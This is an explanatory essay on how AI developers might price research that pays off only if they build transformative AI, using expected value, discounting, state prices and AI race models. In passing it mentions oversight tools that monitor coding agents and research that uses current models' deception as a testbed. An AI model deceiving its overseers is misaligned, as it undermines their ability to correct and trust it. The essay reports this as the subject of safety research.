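# How AI developers should value research that pays off only if they succeed

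## What research pays off only if its developer succeeds?

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fund some research on systems that nobody has built yet. Part of this research will be useful only if the company that funded it goes on to build those systems. If a rival builds them instead, or the technology stops advancing, the company will have gained little from the research. Valuing such research is a bit like pricing an untested drug, except that the payoff may be enormous and would come in a world quite unlike the present one.

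Suppose a company has a few thousand chips free next quarter. One team wants to use them to study how people could supervise an AI system that outperforms every human expert, though no such system exists. A product team wants to use them to make a coding assistant faster, and can forecast how much revenue that will bring in by the end of the quarter. The researchers can't make that kind of forecast. Their result may take two years, and nobody at the company will need it unless the company builds a system that strong.

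AI companies regularly argue over who gets computing power. In The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, current and former employees describe competing for chips with paying customers and with the search and cloud businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to divide up its chips. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on superhuman systems, but the team received nothing close to that, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

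Chips also move quickly from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a week in August 2026 when new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model. In one type of training, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent that week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. A chip that one team gives up rarely sits idle, so giving chips to long-range research leaves fewer for other work.

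### The terms

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its *compute*, or processing capacity, among customers, *capability research* (which makes AI models more capable) and *safety research* (which makes them less likely to cause harm).

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Developers more often talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define by what a system can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, covers a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) allows that AGI might change life no more than the internet or the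 smartphone did. In that case, a company could build a system that meets the definition of AGI but isn't transformative.

*Success* means that a developer builds transformative AI, or is among the leaders when somebody builds it. A developer can succeed in this sense and still lose control of its system or leave most people poorer, and much of the research at issue exists because of those possibilities. *Success-dependent research* is research that pays off only or mostly if the developer that does it succeeds.

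Two quantities describe the bet. The *chance of success*, p, is the probability that the developer succeeds by a given year, so p can't be higher for 2030 than for 2040. The *conditional value*, V, is what the research is worth if the developer succeeds.

V depends in turn on *lead time*, the time from starting the research to having a usable result. A three-year project begun in 2027 won't help with a system that arrives in 2029. Shah and colleagues think powerful systems by 2030 are plausible, so they prefer what they call "anytime" methods, which a developer could quickly add to the way it already trains models. They acknowledge that some other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

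### Who is "we" in "what if we succeed?"

People were asking what success would bring long before any of these companies existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. This would cause an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig closed the first edition of their AI textbook with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*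 (2019) that the idea came from a David Lodge novel, in which a young academic asks a panel of quarrelling theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. By 2013 Russell thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and it was also the title of Russell's 2024 talk on keeping control of such systems.

Good and Russell use "we" to mean humanity, or the whole field of AI. A company deciding how to divide up its chips has to ask about its own success in particular, because it may not be the one that succeeds.

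### Three kinds of dependence

Most projects fall into one of three groups, depending on whether the result would still be useful if a rival built transformative AI and this developer did not, and whether it would be useful if nobody built it. Research that would be useful in neither case has value only if this developer succeeds. Research that would be useful only in the first case has value if any developer succeeds, and research that would be useful in both has value whether or not anyone succeeds.

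Research projects on the same subject can differ in how much their payoff depends on the developer's success. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, is an example. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes a plan for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously stop racing one another for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two months, perhaps six, and use that time for alignment research with systems at the edge of superintelligence. Preparing experiments for those months depends on success about as much as any research can, since a company that is behind has no lead to use. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also works on making superhuman systems safe, but it is an independent nonprofit that looks for designs with provable guarantees. Its work can pay off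 only if somebody else builds the systems and uses them.

Research pays off only if its developer succeeds when nobody else can use the result. This is mostly true of methods that need one company's training data or the internals of one model family, whereas a published method that works on anyone's models has value whichever developer succeeds.

The table applies the two tests to six areas of research. The entries are rough judgements and assume that developers publish their work on society but keep some technical methods private.

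| Research | This developer succeeds | Only a rival succeeds | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of superhuman systems | Very high value | High if the method is public and transfers; otherwise close to nothing | Little |
| Plans for society after transformative AI | High, and the developer can act on them itself | Fairly high, through governments and the public | Little |
| Sharing of gains | High | Nothing for a plan to share this developer's own profits; high for work on taxes or public funds | Some, where it improves ordinary social policy |
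| Welfare of AI systems | High if such systems have interests | High if the rival acts on the findings | Some, if weaker systems have interests too |
| Safety of current products | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Capability research | Very high commercial value | Revenue from products until then | Revenue from products |

More than the other topics, research on sharing the gains from AI includes both work that depends on the developer's success and work that doesn't. A plan to distribute a company's future profits is worthless if the company never makes any. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research, which would be useful whichever company did best. This research includes trials of capital accounts that would give people a stake in AI-driven growth before any disruption arrives. Some of the fund's other topics, such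 as retraining and unemployment insurance, would matter in an ordinary recession.

The welfare row is the least certain. Whether AI systems can have interests is an open question, and there is less public evidence of developers working on it than on the subjects in the other rows. One sign of developer interest is a Google DeepMind job advert, covered in 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*, that listed machine consciousness, economics, law and education among the subjects to explore.

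Capability research differs from the other kinds because it changes p as well as earning money along the way. A new training method makes the developer more likely to succeed, while a study of how to share the proceeds leaves p roughly unchanged or lowers it slightly by using up compute. A developer that compares projects only by what each would be worth after success will miss this difference, which is large in a race.

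### Most projects are mixtures

Few real projects fit in a single row. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They respond by concentrating on methods that fit current models and deferring the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. Much of what they propose, such as monitoring a model's actions and limiting what it can access, also protects today's users.

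Teams at OpenAI also combine research with work on deployed systems. According to the job advert *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, that team studies how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and builds oversight tools already in use, including action monitoring for OpenAI's coding agent. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* publishes research and puts promising techniques into deployed models. At Anthropic, alignment researchers use current models' failures, such as deception, as a testbed for having AI do alignment research. Many of these failures have public benchmarks, so the researchers can measure whether the AI's fixes work. If the automation later works on harder problems, that will be a larger benefit than fixing today's failures.

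Capability research can also contribute to safety. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that the same system could work on alignment. Whether it does will depend on how OpenAI divides its compute at that point.

Suppose a monitoring tool's total benefit to everybody is worth $10 million if nobody builds transformative AI, $30 million if only a rival does, and $100 million if the tool's own developer does. V is then $100 million. Of that, $10 million comes regardless, $20 million more requires only that some developer succeeds, and the other $70 million requires that this one does. A manager who assumes the tool pays off only if the company succeeds overlooks the $30 million that doesn't depend on its success, and one who considers only present uses counts just $10 million.

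At least two leading laboratories now have groups that spend some or all of their time on the world after AGI. Google DeepMind has a team that it describes, in the job advert *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, as "uniquely mandated to map the post-AGI future". Genewein and colleagues have published one such map, which covers four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more compute, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that improves AI. It also sets out a research agenda, including how to test a system when there is no human performance left to compare it with, and how to keep a group of AGIs on course.

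Google DeepMind also advertised for a director of AGI economics to build simulations of a post-AGI economy and question existing assumptions about scarcity, wealth and distribution. The economist Alex Imas took the post in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026).

Anthropic's counterpart is the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder reported that it launched with about 30 people, drawn from teams that test models for dangerous abilities and study AI's effects on society and the economy. Many questions in the agenda Anthropic (2026) published in May concern the present, such as which firms adopt AI. Others presuppose transformative AI, such as what people would do with their time if paid work mattered much less, and how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The answers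 would help the public whichever developer succeeds, but rehearsing with Anthropic's own leaders pays off mainly if Anthropic is in the lead when an intelligence explosion happens.

### Being first, being among the leaders, or reaching a level

People can mean different things by a company "succeeding" at AI, and p depends heavily on which meaning is used. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of five evenly matched developers builds transformative AI within ten years, and that if one does, the other four also do so within those ten years. Each developer's p is then 16 percent if success means being first, 48 percent if it means being among the first three, and 80 percent if it means building transformative AI at all.

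Defining success strictly, as being first, makes developers' estimates of their own chances easier to check. Only one developer can be first, so their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent. If the heads of five companies each put their own chance at 50 percent, some of those estimates are far too high. If success means a place among the first three, the limit is 300 percent, so the same five estimates could all be right. If it means only reaching the level, there is no such limit, because all five companies could do it.

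The right meaning of "succeeds" depends partly on how the race goes. Brockman suggested in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that if the leading laboratories keep improving fast and at roughly the same pace, the one with the most compute will win in the end. In such a race, arriving three weeks early may decide very little, so the position that matters is being "among the leaders". Good's intelligence explosion supports defining success as being first, because if each system speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow until only the first developer has much influence. Shah and colleagues think such a runaway loop is plausible, though they expect no large, sudden jumps in capability as long as compute and research effort rise gradually. That makes "among the leaders" the more useful meaning for most purposes, but it could fail in an intelligence explosion, where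 the stakes are highest.

What counts as success also depends on the research. A company that comes fifth still has to align its own system, so for alignment work, reaching the level is enough. A plan to share large profits only matters if the developer earns them, which a latecomer may never do. Alexander's plan needs a lead measured in months. V therefore changes along with p. In the invented race, the developer with a 16 percent chance of being first would have more influence if it won than a developer that only reached the level within the decade. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of reaching the level by the value of coming first would overstate the value of the research by as much as fivefold.

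## How should a payoff that depends on success be priced?

Once p and V refer to the same kind of success, a developer can price the research by multiplying them. Suppose a project costs c, which the developer pays now whatever happens later. With probability p the developer succeeds and comes out V − c ahead. With probability 1 − p it doesn't succeed and has lost c. Weighting the two futures by their probabilities gives:

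p(V − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pV − c

The project is worth funding if pV is greater than c, which means p must be greater than c/V, the project's *break-even chance*.

Suppose a hypothetical project on controlling very capable systems costs $100 million. If the developer succeeds, $1 trillion depends on whether things then go well, and the research raises the chance that they do by one percentage point. V, the value of the research if the developer succeeds, is therefore 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If p, the chance that the developer succeeds, is 20 percent, the expected value is $2 billion, twenty times the cost. The project breaks even when p is $100 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 percent.

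A trillion dollars is a realistic stake for a leading developer. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Investors paid that price without knowing whether Anthropic would succeed, so it averages over good and bad futures, and the company would presumably be worth much more if it succeeded. The share price also leaves out most of the outcome's effects on everyone else.

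The rule holds only if V is in today's dollars and the money has no better use, which is harder to judge when a company is dividing up a whole budget. The research also must not change p. Suppose success is worth $1 trillion to the developer, and the project takes so many chips from capability research that p falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. That adds $100 million to the project's cost, doubling it.

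### Which number drives the answer?

V is the stake multiplied by the improvement the research makes, so the expected value is p × stake × improvement. Doubling any of the three doubles the expected value. The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | V | Expected value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $2 billion | 1% |
| p is 2 percent | $10 billion | $200 million | 1% |
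| The stake is $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | 10% |
| The research costs $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | 10% |
| The improvement is 0.1 points | $1 billion | $200 million | 10% |
| The improvement is 0.01 points | $100 million | $20 million | 100% |

The project is still worthwhile if any single input is wrong by a factor of ten, but not if two are, so it matters how wrong each input could be. Estimates of p for a leading developer might run from 5 to 50 percent, a factor of ten. The stake might be off by a factor of a hundred, and the improvement could be off by far more.

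Two economic models show how widely reasonable-looking assumptions can differ. In Gan's model of a laboratory's compute, moving more of it from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. These reductions come from a whole laboratory's programme, which reduces the services customers get during the period by 11.5 percent. Gan presents the figures as results of a scenario rather than as forecasts.

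In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) is much less optimistic about what money can buy. He starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction and supposes that spending could remove at most half of it. Under his assumptions, spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion for the United States, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. The made-up project gets a full point for $100 million, over a million times as much per dollar. Extinction is a different outcome from one company's success going badly, and the first dollars spent on a neglected problem probably do more good than later ones, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

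The answer therefore depends mainly on how much the research improves the chance of a good outcome. With p at 20 percent and a stake of $1 trillion, that improvement has to be at least 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. A company would probably do better to estimate the improvement than to argue about whether p is 15 or 25 percent.

### Counting the chance of failure twice

Companies usually discount payoffs that arrive later, and many set a *hurdle rate*, the minimum yearly return they require before funding a project. A hurdle rate may already include an allowance for failure, in which case multiplying the payoff by p counts the same risk twice.

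Suppose the payoff would come in six years and the probability of success is 20 percent. Ignoring ordinary interest, each dollar of payoff is worth 20 cents today. A manager who prefers discount rates can get the same answer with a rate of about 31 percent a year, because 1/1.31⁶ is about 0.2. Either method is fine, but using both counts the risk twice and gives 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 cents on the dollar.

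This *double discounting* cuts the expected value in the example from $2 billion to $400 million and raises the break-even chance from 1 to 5 percent. The project still passes, but it would wrongly fail if V were $1 billion. The correct expected value would then be $200 million, which exceeds the $100 million cost, but double discounting would reduce it to $40 million.

Drug companies have long faced this problem because most drugs fail. They usually use *risk-adjusted net present value*, which means multiplying each future cash flow by the chance that the project gets that far, then discounting it at an ordinary rate. Svennebring and Wikberg (2013), in *Net present value approaches for drug discovery*, give versions of the method for projects that haven't yet found a drug to test. *Assessing the Early Economic Feasibility of a Curative Gene Therapy* uses a 10.1 percent chance of reaching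 the market and a separate discount rate. *Assessing the Value of Further Investment in R&D Using Mixed Methods* weights the cash flows from a graft with a built-in sensor by probability, then discounts them at 10.4 percent.

Discounted at 10.4 percent a year, the six-year payoff with a 20 percent chance of success is worth about 11 cents on the dollar. Some valuers account for the risk of failure with a higher discount rate instead of multiplying by the probability of success. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Assets*, a guide from the consultancy Alacrita, cites a survey of 242 biotech professionals, who used an average rate of 40.1 percent for early-stage projects when they took this approach. Over six years, that rate gives about 13 cents, which is close to the first result. Using the 40.1 percent rate and also multiplying by the 20 percent chance of success would count the risk of failure twice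 and give less than 3 cents.

The mistake is easy to make because people often don't know what a discount rate covers. *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-up Firms*, by the finance professor Damodaran, lists target returns of 50 to 70 percent that venture capitalists use for start-ups. These targets should cover the risk of failure, but Damodaran finds it unclear how they do so. One of his rules for valuing young companies is "Don't let the discount rate become the receptacle for all uncertainties."

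A fixed rate also penalises long projects for a risk that doesn't build up year by year, which is another reason to keep p separate. A rate of 31 percent amounts to a 45 percent chance of success for a payoff in three years, 20 percent for one in six years, and 7 percent for one in ten, yet p can't be lower for a later date. Alacrita's *Pharmaceutical Asset Valuation When to Use NPV vs rNPV* (2018) makes a similar point about drugs, whose risk falls as they pass each trial while the rate stays the same.

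The philosopher Nick Bostrom also avoids counting a risk twice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which addresses a different question, when to launch a superintelligent system. People may die before a late benefit arrives. The model's death rates already include that risk, so Bostrom leaves it out of the discount rate.

### What is a dollar worth after success?

So far a dollar has counted the same in every future. But an extra dollar usually matters less to somebody who is already rich, and success may make a developer's owners very rich. Economists allow for this with *state prices*. A state price is what one dollar paid only in a given future is worth today, and it equals the probability of that future times the worth of a dollar there, compared with a dollar now. The value of a project is then:

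value = sum over futures of (probability × worth of a dollar there × payoff there)

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) starts from a general form of this equation that also applies to shares and bonds. If research pays only after success, the sum has one term, pmV, where m is the value of a dollar after success. The break-even chance is then c/(mV), which reduces to the basic rule when m is 1.

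Suppose an owner has *logarithmic utility*, meaning that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to wealth. If success makes this owner ten times richer, an extra dollar after success adds only as much satisfaction as 10 cents today. With p at 20 percent, the state price is 2 cents. An extra $10 billion of profit after success is worth $200 million today instead of $2 billion, and the break-even chance for a $100 million project rises from 1 to 10 percent.

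Jones, and Andrews and Farboodi in one of their calculations, assume that a dollar's value falls faster than this, in inverse proportion to the square of wealth. A dollar after success would then count for a hundredth of its face value, and the $10 billion would be worth $20 million, less than the project costs. For a self-interested owner, the choice of assumption can matter as much as p.

The factor of a tenth applies to extra dollars for an owner who already has the fortune. The control project in the example affects whether the owner gets the fortune at all, so its first dollars would go to someone who isn't rich yet. If a bad outcome leaves the owner no better or worse off than today, the average dollar gained as the owner's wealth grows tenfold is worth ln(10)/9, or about 26 cents. That makes the project worth roughly $510 million.

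The share of the owner's wealth that is in the company also matters. Someone with 1 percent of their savings in the developer becomes only 9 percent richer if its shares rise tenfold. A dollar after success is still worth about 92 cents to them, unless AI has made the rest of their savings grow too.

An organisation that values the outcome itself may not need to reduce the payoff's value at all, because avoiding a catastrophe is valuable however rich the survivors are. Bostrom summarises earlier work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who pointed out that extra consumption quickly loses value as a society gets richer, while extra years of life keep theirs. People ten times richer might pay ten times as many dollars for the same added year of life. If each dollar is worth a tenth as much, the value of that year is unchanged. A profit-seeking owner and a charity could therefore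 agree on every probability and still value the same alignment project very differently.

Asset prices offer some evidence on m, but it is mixed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them. Both beliefs should raise interest rates, because they make future dollars worth less today. Their benchmark for AI that goes well is growth of 30 percent a year, which would make an economy ten times larger in under nine years. They also find that high rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Andrews and Farboodi note that, at the extreme, an extra dollar might be worth nothing, either because nobody is left to spend it or because everyone already has whatever they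 want.

AI could also make investors poorer. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by half but also halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor's consumption falls by a quarter. Under Chen's assumptions about risk, a dollar in that future is worth about three times as much as it would be if the investor's consumption hadn't changed. AI shares pay well when the investor most needs the money, so people pay extra for them as insurance. If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares in the model sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. The gap narrows if some leaps end in extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payoff.

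AI agents wrote everything in the paper except the preface, in which Chen acknowledges that one result is wrong as written. That result concerns when households would choose to block AI, so the error doesn't affect the share prices.

There may be another reason to want money when transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which a household's wealth at that moment determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards. A dollar held then would buy a share of future income as well as goods.

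Evidence from the bond market is inconclusive. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term US government bond yields fell around them, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Taken at face value, lower yields mean investors came to value future dollars more, the reverse of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts.

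Several explanations are possible, though. The gains from AI might go mostly to people who own risky assets, while holders of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. In a later model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Or AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, and we would learn little about m from that.

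The next table shows what $10 billion of extra profit after success is worth to different owners when p is 20 percent. The first row is for an organisation that weights a dollar equally in every future, as one that values the outcome itself might.

| Who is valuing it | Worth of a dollar after success | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that makes no reduction | 1 | $2 billion |
| Shareholder with 1% of savings in the developer | 0.92 | $1.8 billion |
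| Owner who becomes ten times richer | 0.1 | $200 million |
| The same owner, if dollars lose worth with the square of wealth | 0.01 | $20 million |
| Investor who becomes 25% poorer, on Chen's assumptions | 3.2 | $6.3 billion |

These people can all own shares in the same company. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors when it went public. A founder whose fortune rises with the company should mark down its payoffs after success, while a new shareholder whose job AI might take should mark them up. A developer has to decide whose valuation to use before it adjusts V.

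### Isn't V just guesswork?

Drugs are easier to value than AI research because valuers can work from patient numbers, prices and past trials. In *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026) estimated what drugs are worth from how share prices moved when companies announced trial results. They put the average drug from a smaller company at $2.16 billion, but at only $50 million, net of costs, before human trials begin. The project in *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* resembles the AI example, with a 23 percent chance of success and a $90 million development cost. Its net value is $14.2 million, against $1.9 billion for the AI project. Nearly all of that difference comes from the V assumed for the AI project, which nobody can check against past cases.

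Still, a developer only needs to know whether V is large enough to justify the cost. If p is 20 percent and the project costs $100 million, V must be above $500 million. A developer that is unsure about V can average over its possible values instead of treating it as zero. If V has a 10 percent chance of being $10 billion and a 90 percent chance of being zero, its average is $1 billion, and the project is still worth twice its cost.

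Because the inputs are guesses, Jones tries thousands of combinations of them. The starting risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove ranges from none to all, and the effectiveness of the spending ranges from zero to nearly complete. On average, the best amount to spend is over 8 percent of GDP a year, even if the calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. In most cases it's at least 1 percent, but it can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

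These figures are for a whole society, which gets all the benefit of its own survival, so they don't show that any particular company should spend as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on estimates at the low end of expert opinion. But that figure assumes the payment makes a good outcome certain, so it doesn't show how much safety money can actually buy.

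A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raises this problem and adds that the effect could be negative, since many people working on AI risk think that others in the field have made things worse. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) The developer can still apply the basic rule by using the average effect. Suppose the research has a 60 percent chance of raising the odds of a good outcome by one point and a 40 percent chance of lowering them by one point. The average improvement is 0.2 points, V is $2 billion, and the expected value at p = 20 percent is $400 million. If these two effects are equally likely, V is zero regardless of the size of the stake.

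Break-even figures can also seem more certain than they are. Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence would raise people's average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent. He assumes that success would extend remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. If success extended it only to 60 years, the break-even chance would be 33 percent.

A company that makes rough guesses of V for fifty proposals and funds those with the highest guesses will tend to pick the projects whose value it has overestimated most. It should lower its highest estimates, and lower them further the less evidence they have behind them. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise V, and an especially good reason to ask for evidence that the research would work. It doesn't justify leaving V out of the decision, because that amounts to guessing that V is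 zero.

### When do tiny probabilities take over?

If the value of success, V, has no upper limit, it can outweigh any probability of success, p, however small. A developer with a one-in-a-billion chance of success could justify almost any project by pointing out that the whole future of humanity is at stake.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the Large Hadron Collider, shows how quickly such sums grow when the harm being valued is the destruction of the Earth. The judge Richard Posner had used only $50,000 per life because the risk was so small. The study argues that a life isn't worth less because the danger to it is less likely, and returns to a standard figure of $5 million, or $30 quadrillion for six billion people. It then adds future lives, at $129,000 per person for each year that the Earth has left. Over a billion years, that comes to almost $8 × 10²³, which makes even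 a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of disaster worth nearly $800 million. At that scale, the answer depends mostly on how many future years one chooses to count.

A fixed stake prevents this. In the AI example, the chance that the research turns a bad outcome into a good one is 20 percent times 1 percent, or one in 500. With a stake of $1 trillion and a cost of $100 million, the rule rejects any project for which that chance is below one in 10,000.

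The lower p is, the larger the stake has to be for the developer to fund the example project. At p = 1 percent, $1 trillion is just enough. The stake has to be $100 trillion at one in 10,000, $10 quadrillion at one in a million (a third of the study's figure for everyone alive), and $10 quintillion at one in a billion. At the study's prices, the stake can reach $10 quintillion only if it includes future generations.

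This suggests rough limits, though exactly where to put them is a matter of judgement. Above about 1 percent, the objection has little force, since businesses and patients accept such odds all the time. Between 1 percent and one in 1,000, the error in p may be as large as p itself, so a project should pass by a wide margin. Below about one in 1,000, the objection is serious. Nobody has a track record that would let them tell a one-in-1,000 chance of building transformative AI from a one-in-100,000 chance, yet this hundredfold difference could decide whether a project passes.

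The objection can still apply when p is high, because the improvement can be tiny as well. If p is 20 percent but success would raise the chance of a good outcome by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the chance that the research makes the difference is one in 500,000.

If a company ignores chances below some cut-off, it makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the research programme as a whole than to each part. Otherwise, its decision depends on how it divides up the work. If the $100 million project were split into a hundred equal parts, each would have about a one-in-50,000 chance of making the difference. A company that ignored chances that small would reject all hundred parts, even though it would have accepted the whole project.

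A developer also can't escape the risk by funding many success-dependent projects, because they all lose their payoff if the developer doesn't succeed. A drug company with fifty unlikely drug candidates, by contrast, can expect a few to work, because their trials mostly fail for separate reasons.

Even a leading developer can have a tiny p if it plans for a very specific future. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of a lead of several months if it succeeds, and a 5 percent chance of using that lead for the experiments it has prepared. Multiplying these gives a p of 1 in 1,000. If V is $10 billion, preparing the experiments is worth $10 million, so the developer shouldn't spend $100 million preparing them.

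## What else is true if the developer succeeds?

The 10 percent chance of a long lead in that last sum is a chance *given success*. The chance across all futures would be lower, because a developer that fails has rarely been far ahead. Everything else that goes into V should also be estimated given success, because research that pays off only after success has to suit the world in which success happens, which differs from the average possible world. A developer that builds transformative AI probably had plenty of chips and money, the methods it bet on probably kept working, and no government stopped it.

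The developer's methods matter a lot, because much technical safety research suits only one way of building AI. A technique for reading the internals of today's neural networks may be useless on a system that works differently.

Here is an example with invented numbers. There is a 60 percent chance that today's methods stay dominant until somebody builds transformative AI. If they do, a certain developer has a 30 percent chance of success. If other methods take over, most of its experience and equipment lose their value, and its chance is only 2 percent. Out of 1,000 possible futures, today's methods stay dominant in 600, and the developer succeeds in 180 of those. Other methods take over in the remaining 400, and it succeeds in 8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, does the same count with fractions:

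P(today's methods | success) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.188 ≈ 0.96

So p is 18.8 percent, and if the developer succeeds, it almost certainly did so with today's methods.

This makes research suited to other methods less valuable. Suppose a project is worth $10 billion if the developer succeeds with some other method, and nothing otherwise. A manager might multiply $10 billion by the 40 percent chance that other methods take over and by the 18.8 percent chance of success, and get $752 million. But the two things happen together in only 8 futures out of 1,000, so the project is worth $80 million. If it costs $100 million, it will look like a bargain to the manager even though it loses money on average. The manager would make the opposite mistake with a project worth $10 billion only if the developer succeeds with today's methods, pricing it at about $1.1 billion when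 it's worth $1.8 billion.

The size of the correction depends on how badly the developer would do if methods changed.

| Chance of success if other methods take over | Chance that they took over, given success | Value of the project for other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | 18% | $400 million |
| 2.5% | 5% | $100 million |
| 2% | 4% | $80 million |
| 0.5% | 1% | $20 million |

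In the first row, the developer would do equally well either way, so we learn nothing about methods from its success. The project breaks even at a 2.5 percent chance of success. Nobody can tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent one here, so on the original numbers the project is close to a toss-up, which is still far from $752 million.

There are two reasons not to drop such research altogether. Working on other methods could make the developer better at them, which would raise the 2 percent. A charity could also reasonably fund the same project at a much higher price, because it doesn't care which developer ends up using the result.

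A developer's success is also evidence about the society around it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* compares several routes to AGI. In one, a "silent" intelligence explosion, AGI arrives while the world's main institutions are still much as they are today. Preparing to automate safety research then looks especially important, and preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying. In another, AI has already greatly boosted the economy by the time anyone can build AGI, so AI is a far bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up. A developer whose main strength is using AI to speed up its own research is more likely to succeed on the first route, so it should prepare more for that one. A developer whose strength is selling AI to every industry has more reason to prepare for the second.

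### Is winning bad news?

Economists have studied auctions in which the winner tends to overpay, a problem called the *winner's curse*. Say an oil field is worth $100 million to whoever drills it, but nobody knows that yet. Geologists at five companies estimate its value at $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $120 million and $140 million. The estimates are right on average. Each company bids 10 percent below its own estimate to leave room for profit, so the most optimistic one wins, pays $126 million and loses $26 million. Before the auction, no company had reason to think its own estimate was too high, but winning is evidence that it was. A careful bidder therefore bases its bid on what the field would be worth if its own estimate turned out to be the highest of the five.

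A developer that wins an AI race moved faster than everyone else, and one way to move fast is to skip precautions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will stick to its safety rules under pressure. It has a 10 percent chance of winning if it sticks to them and a 30 percent chance if it drops them. If it wins, there is a 75 percent chance that it dropped them. A safety method that takes six months of patient testing is then worth half of what it seemed to be, because the developer will be patient enough to use it in only a quarter of the futures where it wins, rather than half. A cruder method that a hurried team would use may be the better choice.

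But developers can also be fast because they're good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that helps separate the two reasons, though newer models relax some of its assumptions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

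Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

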